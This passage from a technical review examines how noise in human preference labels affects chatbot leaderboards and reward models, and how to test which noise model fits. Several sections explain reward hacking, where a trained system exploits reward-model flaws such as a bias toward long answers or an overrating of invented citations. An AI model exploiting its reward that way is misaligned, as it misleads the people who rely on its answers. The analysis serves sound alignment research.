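The additions that most improved the fit were different from those that most changed the order. Allowing tie rates to vary had little effect on the ranking, but it cut one model's error in predicting ties on held-out votes by about half. Adding more tie parameters lost nearly all of this improvement, a sign of overfitting. Adding spreads and correlations changed the order most. In the version of Bradley-Terry that counts ties as half-wins, they cut the error by 41% on the votes used for fitting but by only 1% on held-out votes, so there is little evidence that the new order is better.

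Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, gave each labeller a sharpness, as Jin and colleagues' model does. They started with an early set of 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from about 13,000 internet addresses. To have enough votes to judge each person, they kept only the 42 labellers with at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 votes on 20 models. Predictions improved slightly, with the chance of correctly telling a win from a loss rising from 75.0% to 75.8%. Only models with nearly equal scores changed places.

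At least one of those changes was unrelated to the labellers. Liu and colleagues compared their method with the older Elo system, which adjusts two models' scores after every vote, so its scores depend on the order of the votes. Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, but fitting all the votes at once reversed their order, whether or not the fit included the labellers' sharpness.

Modelling the labellers helped much more when Liu and colleagues corrupted some of the 42 labellers' labels, for example by reversing or randomising them. For most kinds of corruption, the labeller model reduced the number of inconsistencies with the original ranking by about 70%. The method assumes that most people label responsibly, and it doesn't cover the thousands of visitors who voted only a few times.

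Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, analysed nearly all of the same early votes without assuming a curve. They used a machine-learning program to predict how often each model would beat each other model on a given prompt, then turned the predictions into Borda, Rank Centrality and Bradley-Terry-type scores. All three resulting rankings largely agreed with the one published for these votes. The Bradley-Terry-type ranking differed most, perhaps because they computed it by least squares on log-odds, which gives lopsided pairs a lot of weight.

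Frauen and colleagues mainly improved the confidence intervals. Intervals computed directly from the program's predictions shrank almost to nothing because they didn't account for the program's errors. Frauen and colleagues correct each prediction using the difference between the actual and predicted votes, and give more weight to votes on pairs that the site seldom compares. In simulations with known scores, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value at most 20% of the time, and the corrected ones between 85% and 97%.

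### What more votes can't fix

All these intervals measure sampling error, the chance variation in which votes came in. For a model with *n* votes and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 50/√n percentage points. At about 1,000 votes, that is 1.6 points, the same size as the estimated shift from switching between experts and crowdworkers after sampling error is removed. The chatbots in Ameli and colleagues' data average about 21,000 votes each, which gives a standard error of about a third of a point. If the shift between groups is similar there, it is about five times the standard error, but the published intervals don't include it.

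Random carelessness mostly adds to sampling error, so collecting more votes reduces its effect, though some remains when comparisons are unbalanced. Hostile votes do as much harm on a large leaderboard as on a small one if they make up the same share of the votes. If most visitors prefer long or polished answers, more votes don't remove the effect of that preference either.

Frauen and colleagues' correction can't remove such errors, because it assumes that, among prompts with the same recorded features, whether a pair gets a vote doesn't depend on which answer people would prefer. If visitors tend to vote only when an answer annoys them, for instance, the assumption fails and the corrected intervals will be centred on the wrong value.

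Replacing visitors with an AI judge only changes whose preferences count. Jha had three open-weight AI models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed with the crowdworkers 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the experts. The models also changed their choices on 24% to 45% of comparisons when Jha swapped the order of the answers.

The effect of who votes can be measured directly by having a second group judge the same answers and recording who gave each label. Jha checked four datasets for both features and found them in only two. Of the other two, PRISM never has two people judge the same conversation, and HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its labellers.

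## What do label errors do to a reward model and the AI trained on it?

A reward model, unlike a leaderboard, has to score answers that nobody has labelled, and developers then use the scores to train another system. The reward model learns from many similar pairs at once, which reduces the harm from random errors. Errors that follow a pattern can do more harm, because the reward model learns the pattern and the system trained on its scores exploits it.

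### One label per pair

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note that reward models also have far fewer labels per item than Chatbot Arena, which had over 26,000 votes for each model. In a typical reward model dataset, each answer appears in only one comparison. If each answer's score were estimated separately, as in the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, no comparisons would link one pair to another, and a single wrong label would put its pair in the wrong order.

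A reward model avoids this by computing the score from the answer's content. Suppose that 1,000 pairs each contrast a correct answer with an incorrect one, and labellers choose the incorrect answer by mistake in 100 of them. The labels still favour the correct answer in the other 900, so the model learns to reward correctness, and it can give the correct answer the higher score even in the 100 mislabelled pairs.

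Labelling biases spread the same way. If 60% of labels favour the longer of two equally good answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model learns to score the longer one about 0.41 points higher. It then adds those points to other long answers, including ones no labeller has seen.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on 40,000 pairs and tested it on pairs whose worse answer was deliberately longer and better formatted. It picked the better answer in 33.6% of these pairs, where guessing would get 50%, and in 76.4% of the same benchmark's easy pairs. Some of the preference for length may come from the language model they started with and not from the labels.

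Accuracy on ordinary pairs can hide such a flaw, because training doesn't sample answers the way a test does. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers the system writes has an invented citation, and the reward model greatly overrates those answers but orders all other pairs correctly. A random pair includes such an answer about 0.2% of the time, so the reward model is at least 99.8% accurate. In best-of-N sampling, the system writes N answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 answers, there is a 1% chance that at least one has an invented citation. With 500 answers, the chance is 39%, and the system will usually keep that answer. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse, because it makes high-scoring answers more common.

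This is why errors at the top of the scale count most. Overrating one poor item misplaces only that item on a leaderboard, but in training it can change most of what the system writes. Duan and colleagues found that a Bradley-Terry model's scores diverged from those of a trusted "gold" reward model as they selected more strongly for high scores. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports the problem in simulated walking tasks too, where fitted rewards bunched towards the middle of the range and acting on them gave much lower returns than acting on the true reward.

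### How much random error can training survive?

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) is the best-known early test. The researchers trained a large reward model, the "gold model", on human labels and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller, 770-million-parameter language model generated pairs of Reddit summaries and pairs of chatbot answers, which the gold model labelled. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels and trained the small model on the result by direct preference optimisation. They measured its win rate, which is how often the gold model scored its new answers higher than those it gave before this training.

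Adding 10 percentage points of noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, the figure given in the paper's abstract, but only when more than 40% of labels are already wrong. When fewer than 30% are wrong, the same increase lowers the win rate by less than 10 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time, though at 50% it did slightly worse than before training.

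The curve has this shape because a flip rate of ε multiplies each win probability's distance from one half by 1 − 2ε. Raising the flip rate from 10% to 20% cuts this factor by a quarter, from 0.8 to 0.6, while raising it from 40% to 50% cuts it from 0.2 to zero.

A more recent experiment found an effect that looks much milder. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the labels in HelpSteer2 with random ones and trained reward models with 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. With half the labels random, average accuracy fell only from 0.843 to 0.757.

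Replacing half of HelpSteer2's labels with random grades reverses only about 21% of all the labels. There are seven grades, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", so a random grade keeps the original direction three times in seven, reverses it three times in seven and gives a tie once in seven. Random labels act like flipping half as many labels, so randomizing half the dataset has the same effect as flipping 25% of it.

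| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | Flip rate with the same effect | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.843 |
| 25% | 11% | 12.5% | 0.804 |
| 50% | 21% | 25% | 0.757 |
| 75% | 32% | 37.5% | 0.722 |
| 100% | 43% | 50% | 0.532 |

Put this way, the two experiments agree quite well, as both curves are shallow at first and steep near 50%. In the table, accuracy falls by 12 points over the first 37.5 points of flips and by 19 over the last 12.5.

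The drops are still smaller than in Gao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. RewardBench measures how well a reward model orders a fixed set of pairs, while a win rate also depends on what the trained system learns from the scores. Afsharrad and colleagues' model was also about ten times larger and had already learned to follow instructions. Small differences in their table mean little, because the scores for single categories are noisy. For example, accuracy on reasoning rose from 0.619 with half the labels random to 0.724 with three quarters random.

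The design of the reward model also affects how much label errors reduce its accuracy. Duan and colleagues flipped 10% to 40% of the labels on 40,000 pairs and compared the ordinary Bradley-Terry model with one that builds each score from a small number of non-negative factors. With 40% of labels flipped, their model was about as accurate as the ordinary one with 10% to 20% flipped. Like the corrected losses described earlier, this is a remedy for random flips, although the model's scores also tracked response length less closely than the ordinary model's did.

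### Why random flips are a poor stand-in for human error

Random flips affect obvious pairs as often as close ones, so they do more damage than most human errors. They do less damage than a bias that labelers share, though, because they average out over similar pairs.

*Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) shows how much the first difference can matter. A program learned to land a simulated spacecraft using comparisons of the program's actions. About 25% of the labels were wrong in each noisy condition. The table gives the program's final score under several kinds of error. The "critic" is a second network that predicts how well the landing will go from the current position.

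| Errors | Comparisons only | Comparisons and critic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Independent flips | 70 | 259 |
| Errors on near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Errors towards one position | 250 | 263 |
| Choosing the first option when unsure | 249 | 263 |

Without the critic, independent flips ruined the result, while other kinds of error barely affected it. With the critic, no kind of error made a difference. The harm is therefore hard to predict from the noise rate alone, or from the kind of error without knowing the training method.

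Gao and colleagues found instead that three types of noise did similar harm at the same error rate: random flips, errors from the Bradley-Terry curve, and errors from normally distributed mistakes in the scores, which amounts to Thurstone's model. One possible reason is that both answers in each pair came from the same small model, so few pairs may have differed much in quality. None of the three types was a shared bias, so the finding doesn't extend to labellers who all favour long answers.

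The position errors in the table are an unusually harmless bias, because a program can't raise an action's score by having it appear first. A bias toward longer answers would be easy to exploit, since a chatbot can easily write longer ones.

In their other, even milder test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels up or down by one grade. This can turn "slightly better" into a tie, but it never reverses a preference. Accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 even when they moved every label.

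Real labellers also make errors that depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about an agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it take the long way round a hole, while someone who trusts it may prefer the short path along the edge. If most labellers underestimate the robot, their labels will agree with one another and the robot will learn to be too cautious. Errors can also grow during training, which a noise model with a fixed flip rate can't represent. Wen and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong answers from a system that had learned from human approval.

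### Is it enough to get the order right?

Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate win probabilities. In best-of-N sampling, only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score, or changing the scores in any other way that keeps their order, selects the same answer. They call the goal *order consistency*, meaning that the reward model puts any two answers in the same order as their true scores. A well-fitted Bradley-Terry model achieves this, but other models can too.

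Order consistency can't be checked directly because labels contain errors. Sun and colleagues assume that the probability of a correct label rises from one half towards 1 as the gap between the two responses grows. The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models both satisfy this assumption. Given enough data, the order that agrees with the most labels is then the true one, as with MASTER, unless labellers share a bias.

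The formal guarantee applies to fewer cases than the argument does, because it requires a reward model that agrees with more than 85% of the labels. If 25% of labels are wrong, no model that scores the answers can agree with more than 75% of the labels on average, so the guarantee doesn't cover many human datasets.

An alternative to Bradley-Terry is to train an ordinary classifier on individual answers, labeling the chosen answer in each pair a winner and the rejected answer a loser. The classifier learns to predict from a single answer whether it won, and the logarithm of the predicted odds is the answer's score. Some decent answers will be labeled losers, but similar answers will have won in other pairs. The classifier estimates an answer's chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, which is its Borda score, from the answer's content instead of by counting its wins.

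Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry reward models with classifiers in more than 12,000 training runs. They used six language models to write the answers, prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, and gold reward models in place of human labellers. To test the effect of label errors, they trained on 40,000 labels with error rates from 5% to 38%. They then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 answers and scored the picks with the gold model. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. As the error rate rose, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook Bradley-Terry. The classifiers also stayed ahead when the researchers varied the number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed level of labeller skill.

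The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly at every error rate, because the labellers chose according to the logistic function of the gap times a constant for their skill. The classifiers' advantage therefore can't come from noisy labels violating the model, and must come from how the programs learn from limited data. It may not carry over to reward models in general use, because Sun and colleagues trained small networks and decision trees on fixed numerical summaries of the answers, whereas developers often retrain the whole language model.

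The argument from order also applies better to best-of-N sampling than to reinforcement learning, where the sizes of the gaps between scores matter. Suppose a system is equally likely to write three answers with true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a reward model puts them in the right order but scores them 0, 1 and 10. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting system. With a penalty of weight 1, the ideal result makes each answer's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its score. The true scores would give the three answers probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%, while the reward model's scores give the top answer more than 99.9%. If a labelling error put that answer on top, the trained system would almost never write the other two.

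### Soft labels and graded preferences

Ordinary training treats "slightly better" and "significantly better" as the same label. A *soft label* instead gives the probability that an answer is better. Afsharrad and colleagues tested one scheme that assigns 95%, 85%, 75% or 65% to the preferred answer, depending on the strength of the preference. With a Bradley-Terry loss, this pulls the gap between the two answers' scores towards 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 or 0.6. The percentages are therefore a guess about the size of the gaps that cannot be confirmed from the labels.

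Other schemes involve similar guesses. One requires a larger gap, or margin, for stronger preferences. Another, from the HelpSteer2 paper, gives stronger preferences more weight in the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues instead extend the idea behind Rao and Kupper's model of ties. They assume that a labeller's grade depends on where their impression of the gap falls among six thresholds, and they learn the thresholds and the scores together from the data. The table shows average RewardBench accuracy for the version whose thresholds are symmetrical around zero.

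| Dataset and starting model | Margin | Weighted loss | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.722 | 0.843 |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 0.749 | 0.800 | 0.694 | 0.779 |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.807 | 0.768 |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 0.771 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.807 |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 0.727 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.749 |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.764 |

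Soft labels came last in four of the six rows and first in one. Learned thresholds have the highest average, 0.785 against 0.738 for soft labels, but they don't score highest in every row. The choice of starting model changes the results about as much as the choice of loss.

Using the grades helped. A plain Bradley-Terry model, which ignores them, misordered 433 RewardBench pairs after training on HelpSteer2, while the model with learned thresholds misordered 282. When the model with thresholds misordered a pair, the two scores differed by 0.5 points on average, compared with 3.8 for the plain model. Afsharrad and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign of better-calibrated confidence, but it could partly reflect a difference in scale between the two models' scores.

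A soft label can also record how people voted. If four of five labellers choose Answer 1, its soft label is 80%. With a Bradley-Terry loss, training on this label is the same as training on all five labels separately, each with a fifth of the weight. Such a soft label therefore keeps the minority's votes but adds no new way of representing disagreement, which may be why training on every individual label helped the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* so little.

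Label smoothing gives every pair the same soft label, and its results are mixed. Duan and colleagues found that with 40,000 training pairs, it lowered RewardBench accuracy from 64.5% to 61.1% for one small model and raised it from 75.7% to 76.6% for another. With 400,000 pairs, it raised accuracy by about two percentage points for both.

### Should developers discard contested pairs?

Throwing away close pairs seems sensible if their labels are the least reliable. Gao and colleagues tried this by keeping only pairs in which the better answer had at least an 80% chance of winning, according to the gap in scores. This removed more than half the data, yet it consistently improved the trained model when errors were more common on close pairs. It didn't help against random flips, which are as frequent among the pairs that remain. A much stricter cut-off made results worse because too few pairs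 were left. The filter also had an unrealistic advantage because it used the gold model's own scores.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, ran a version that a developer could use. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's comparisons, computed the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps. They then used the new reward models to train three language models, and GPT-4 compared the language models' answers with the ones that people had preferred in the dataset.

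| Language model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, random subset | Win rate, widest gaps | Share of pairs kept by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |

The gains are probably real, but they are somewhat smaller than the table shows. Lin and colleagues tried several subset sizes and reported the best result, but they had only one result for training on all pairs. For Mistral, even a random subset beat the full dataset by 4.5 points, which gives an idea of how much luck affects the scores.

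The filtered reward models were also no more accurate on held-out labels than the others. They only gave wider gaps, as expected after training on pairs with wide gaps. The language models may have improved because wider gaps gave them a stronger training signal, rather than because the filter removed mistakes.

This filter keeps a pair whenever the reward model scores the two responses far apart, even if the model prefers the response that the label rejects. The pairs it drops aren't necessarily the ones people disagree about. *Diverging Preferences* found that small gaps between the scores of ordinary reward models identify divisive pairs no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues' results are therefore evidence for dropping pairs that a reward model scores closely, which is different from dropping pairs on which people's votes were split.

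In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) took pairs of Reddit summaries that several people had compared and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. One set had the highest agreement, one the lowest, one a balanced range, and one was a random sample. The balanced set produced the most accurate reward model, and the low-agreement set was clearly the worst. Contested pairs were therefore useful when mixed with others but made a poor training set on their own.

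The balanced set's advantage depended on what the researchers measured. They compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
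| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The balanced set was best for coherence and relevance but far behind the high-agreement set on factual consistency. A developer who cares most about accuracy might reasonably prefer the high-agreement set. The random sample did fairly well on everything, which suggests that leaving the data alone is a decent default.

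A study of human labels for control tasks also found little benefit from filtering out examples on which labellers disagreed. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) collected crowd labels for a simulated body learning to stand, walk and run. Training only on high-agreement examples did not meaningfully improve the body's performance.

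Simulations that seem to favour filtering often don't test the effect of deleting pairs from a dataset. In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the researchers gave between 10% and 80% of pairs a win probability between 40% and 60%. The reward models then led to worse choices, under both Bradley-Terry and Thurstone, and the researchers suggest that filtering may be necessary. But the near-even pairs replaced clearer ones, so the result shows that a clear pair is worth more than a near-even pair, not that a developer who already has both would gain by deleting the near-even ones.

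Whether a contested pair is worth keeping depends on why people split. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a near-even vote can mean either that two answers are about equally good or that the difference is hard to notice. Suppose a long answer about medication contains one dangerous dose, and only a few labellers spot it. The vote may be close to even, and a filter that removes contested pairs would then discard one of the few signals that such mistakes matter. Xing also shows that comparisons alone, however many, generally can't separate the two cases, so someone has to check the answers more carefully to find the mistake.

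If people disagree about a pair because they want different things, deleting it removes evidence of that difference. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues for fixing disagreement caused by inattention or unclear guidelines, and for recording and analysing disagreement that comes from the task itself. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer can use such pairs.

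Developers can also avoid creating so many close pairs. Sun and colleagues calculate that if two answers to a prompt are drawn at random from one system, and the spread of their scores matches the labeller's skill in a simple way, about 67.5% of labels are right. They propose comparing answers to different prompts, which tend to be further apart in quality. If the average score varies as much between prompts as scores vary between answers to the same prompt, accuracy rises to about 72.5%. In their experiments this improved the selected answers, especially when the two answers to each prompt were similar in quality. But reward models supplied all the labels, and a person may find it much harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a good explanation of bread and a fair explanation of tax law.

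## How can one find out which noise model fits a set of labels?

Dropping contested pairs, correcting for flips and weighting labellers each help with some errors and make others worse, so it helps to know which errors the labels contain before choosing a remedy. The checks below run roughly from easiest to most demanding. They can show that a noise model is wrong, and sometimes how, but none of them detects a bias that all labellers share. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, give the same warning about AI judges, since a judge with a steady bias towards long answers can be perfectly consistent.

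### Are the items linked, and how evenly?

The easiest check is to draw each item as a point and join each pair that someone has compared. If the drawing falls into separate pieces, no method can rank the items in one piece against those in another. For the same reason, as Cattelan notes, two studies can be combined only if they share at least one item.

Linked items can still lack finite Bradley-Terry scores. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* gives Ford's 1957 result that this happens exactly when the items can be split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them. The simplest example is an item that has never lost.

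The drawing also shows whether the labels can reveal a misfit at all. If labellers compare only the n − 1 pairs needed to link n items, Bradley-Terry can match every win share exactly, however badly the labels violate it. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests detect nothing in this case. The earlier five-item example, in which slips put B above A, was of this kind. Each further pair closes a loop and adds one check on the model's fit.

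Uneven designs also make some gaps much less certain than others. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) prove in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that if each label is treated as a wire of equal resistance between two items, the error in a fitted gap depends on the electrical resistance between the two items, plus a term that grows when the network has a bottleneck. With 60 labels directly comparing two nearly equal items, the standard error of their gap is 0.26. If the 60 labels instead connect the two items through a chain of three links with 20 labels each, the resistance is nine times as large and the standard error is 0.77.

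Earlier theory mostly required all pairs to have fairly similar chances of being compared. Han and colleagues show that, with many items and pairs picked at random, these chances can be as uneven as one likes, as long as the least likely pair still has a high enough chance. This makes it less worrying when popular items collect most of the labels, but the proof assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model.

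### Upsets against the fitted gap

Once the items are linked, the next step is to fit Bradley-Terry and compare how often the lower-scored item won with how often the model predicts it would. Suppose labellers compare each pair of four items 140 times, and A, B, C and D win 366, 266, 154 and 54 comparisons. The fitted strengths are in the ratio 27:9:3:1.

| Pair | Fitted gap | Upsets expected | Upsets observed |
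|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.1 | 35 | 26 |
| B and C | 1.1 | 35 | 27 |
| C and D | 1.1 | 35 | 28 |
| A and C | 2.2 | 14 | 15 |
| B and D | 2.2 | 14 | 13 |
| A and D | 3.3 | 5 | 13 |

The upset rate falls from 19% for neighbours to 10% for items two places apart, then barely falls further. A chi-squared test gives 20.8 on 3 degrees of freedom, and a value that large would occur in about one in 9,000 datasets if the model were right. A model with slips fits the counts well. With a flip rate of 8.5% and neighbours 1.9 apart, the expected numbers of upsets at the three distances are 27, 14 and 12.

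The pattern to look for in the plot is fewer upsets than the fitted curve predicts on close pairs and more on distant ones. It appears because the fit has already accounted for some of the slips by shrinking the gaps from 1.9 to 1.1.

A levelling-off suggests slips but doesn't prove them. If 140 people each judged all six pairs, the same table could arise because everyone reverses about one label in twelve, or because 12 people reverse every label. Those 12 may have misread the instructions, or they may have the opposite preferences from everyone else.

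The check also needs distant pairs, because the 19% upset rate among the three neighbouring pairs fits a gap of 1.4 without slips as well as a gap of 1.9 with them. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, met this problem when they fitted a win curve with an adjustable slope and a floor to 15 sets of results. They could not rule out a floor of zero in most sports and games, where opponents tend to be well matched, but they found clear evidence for upsets at any distance in many animal hierarchies, where the typical gap is much larger.

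Their curve includes two noise models as extremes. It reduces to Bradley-Terry when it has no floor, and to noisy sorting with one error rate for every pair when it has a floor and an infinitely steep slope. One can therefore tell from the fitted slope and floor which of the two models a dataset resembles more.

### Cycles, and why counting them is weak

A cycle of majorities can be a sign that the model fits badly, but chance also produces cycles. When three items are equally good, each majority is a coin toss, and the three majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time. To estimate how many cycles to expect, one can simulate new labels from the fitted model, with as many labels on each pair as in the real data, and count the cycles in each simulated table.

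In the four-item dataset, the majorities form no cycles, and the fitted model predicts almost none. Counting cycles among single labels doesn't help much either. If we split the labels at random into 140 sets, each with one label per pair, the fitted model predicts 45 ± 7 cycles, and the real labels give about 51. So counting cycles misses slips that the upset check easily detects.

The sizes of the majorities are more informative than their directions. Under Bradley-Terry, two win probabilities in a triple fix the third, and *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) measures intransitivity as the departure from that value in log-odds. Here A beats B by 114 to 26 and B beats D by 127 to 13, so A should beat D 98% of the time. A actually wins 91% of the time, a difference of about three standard errors. Slips therefore look like intransitivity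 on this measure, even though the order is consistent.

Singh and Davidov compared the two approaches in a simulation with 30 items, ten comparisons per pair and a misfit confined to four of the items. Counting cycles detected the misfit 8% of the time, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows. Adding up the squared differences between observed and fitted results detected it 82% of the time. They designed the test for graded outcomes, such as points margins, and say that their version for win-or-lose labels still needs work.

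The test rejected the model that gives each team a single score in all nine seasons of American professional basketball it was applied to. However, the teams involved in cycles changed a good deal from year to year, so a misfit can be real without revealing anything lasting about particular items. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds that when cycles are measured against a fitted Bradley-Terry model, they have already distorted that baseline.

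Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, fit a model's scores to half of each pair's labels and test the model by measuring how far the other half departs from the fit. They set the cut-off by simulating labels from the model. The test needs several labels per pair. On public chatbot votes, about 10% of random splits exceeded the cut-off when the data covered only a few of the most-compared chatbots, but about 60% did with 21 chatbots. Thurstone's model and Bradley-Terry both fitted worse as the number of chatbots grew.

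Position may explain part of that misfit, because the test treats "X shown first" and "Y shown first" as separate comparisons, and neither model allows for an advantage of being first. A misfit also doesn't necessarily change the ranking much. Ameli and colleagues' 30 noise models ranked chatbots in nearly the same order. With enough votes, a test will reject any simple model.

### Separate fits for groups of labellers

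If the table identifies the labellers, one can fit each group's labels separately and plot the second group's scores against the first's. Points along a straight line with a slope below 1 suggest that the second group has the same preferences but judges less sharply. If the line flattens at both ends, the second group probably makes more slips, since slips shrink large gaps most. Points scattered off the line suggest different preferences or different biases.

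Some scatter in the plot is inevitable, so it has to be compared with a baseline. One way to get a baseline is to split the labellers at random many times and measure how far the scores differ between the groups. When experts and crowdworkers judged the MultiPref answers, for instance, the ranking stayed the same but the win rates differed by more than chance would easily explain.

In the four-item dataset, knowing who gave each label would show whether everyone makes occasional mistakes or 12 people reverse every comparison. If 12 people are responsible, nearly all 13 choices of D over A will come from them, and they will also have chosen D over B and C over A.

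Often nobody knows which groups to compare. Fang and colleagues report a proof that one can in general use pooled win probabilities to distinguish two hidden groups, each following Bradley-Terry, if there are at least five items and labellers compare every pair. The proof is of limited help because it assumes the win probabilities are known exactly and allows exceptions, such as two groups of equal size with opposite tastes.

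### Predicting held-out labels

One can compare noise models by withholding some labels, fitting each model to the rest, and checking which model gives the withheld labels the highest probability. Withholding labels at random mostly tests predictions about pairs the model was fitted to. To test whether a model extends to new pairs or new labellers, one can withhold every label for some pairs or every label from some labellers.

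Jerdee and Newman withheld a fifth of the results at random and repeated this at least 50 times for each dataset. Their curve with a slope and a floor predicted the withheld results at least as well as every alternative. Ranking by fewest contradictions usually gave much worse probabilities, but it was comparable and sometimes better at naming the winner. So the best model for predicting labels need not give the best order. Plain Bradley-Terry also did markedly worse than Bradley-Terry with a mild assumption that pulls extreme scores towards the middle. A fair comparison should therefore include that assumption in every model, or a richer model may predict better only because it curbs extreme scores.

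The differences between models are often small. In the four-item dataset, allowing for slips raises the average log-probability of a label by only about 0.01, although the chi-squared test decisively rejects the simpler model. Huang, Sun and Yang compared Bradley-Terry with the raw win share of each pair and found differences of 0.001 to 0.007, all in Bradley-Terry's favour. They combined this comparison with three measures of fit and flagged a task as probably misfitting if at least two of the four gave a warning. With GPT-5 as judge, they flagged two of eight tasks. They flagged none after discarding the sets of comparisons with the most cycles, but that result is partly circular because one of the measures detects cycles.

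Finally, one can resample the labels, refit the model and see how often each item changes place. If each person gave many labels, it is better to resample people, because one person's labels tend to agree with each other. One can also compare the orders that different noise models produce. If the orders match, the choice between the models hardly matters for the ranking. A stable order can still be wrong, because slips in an unbalanced design or a shared bias will produce the same mistake in every resample.

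### What to collect

Most of these checks are impossible on a table that records only the two items and the winner.

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Who gave each label | Fitting groups separately, finding people who reverse answers, resampling people |
| Several labellers on the same pair | Checking the fit on single pairs |
| The same person on the same pair, some days later | Separating inconsistent errors from settled preferences |
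| Ties | Telling a lack of preference from a split between people |
| Strength of preference | Telling near ties from strong, opposed preferences |
| Which item came first | Estimating a position effect |
| How the pair was chosen | Simulating the design correctly |

Skipped questions need their own code, or they may be recorded as ties. In Cattelan's data on foreign universities, 91 of the 303 students accidentally skipped the comparison between Paris and Milan.

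Ignoring the order of presentation can bias the scores. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (Yan, 2025) simulates comparisons in which the item listed first has an advantage. When the model ignored this advantage, the largest error in the scores did not shrink as the number of items grew. Including the advantage in the model largely solved the problem. The simulation is harsher than a well-run study because it always lists the same item first in a given pair. Randomising the order would spread the advantage over all the items and turn most of the bias into noise.

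### How many labels does a pair need?

Suppose the more popular of two items wins with probability 1/2 + λ. By an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963, the chance that it fails to win a majority of N independent labels is at most

e^(−2Nλ²).

For a 60/40 pair, λ is 0.1. Setting the bound to 5% gives N = log(20) / (2 × 0.1²), or about 150 labels. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for any distribution of values between 0 and 1. A normal approximation gives a smaller N.

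| True split | Labels, Hoeffding | Labels, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 52/48 | 3,750 | 1,700 |
| 55/45 | 600 | 270 |
| 60/40 | 150 | 65 |
| 70/30 | 38 | 15 |

Even 65 labels per pair is more than most projects can collect. With 100 items, 150 labels on each of the 4,950 pairs would come to 742,500. The labels must also be independent, so 150 answers from ten people would not be enough. Slips increase the number needed. At a flip rate of 10%, the factor of roughly 1.6 given earlier raises 150 labels to about 234.

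*Hybrid-MST* (Li, Mantiuk and colleagues, 2018) cites international standards for testing picture quality that require at least 15 people to compare every pair. On a pair that splits people 60/40, the majority of 15 labels is right only 79% of the time. That can still be enough for a ranking, because a fitted model also uses each item's results against all the others.

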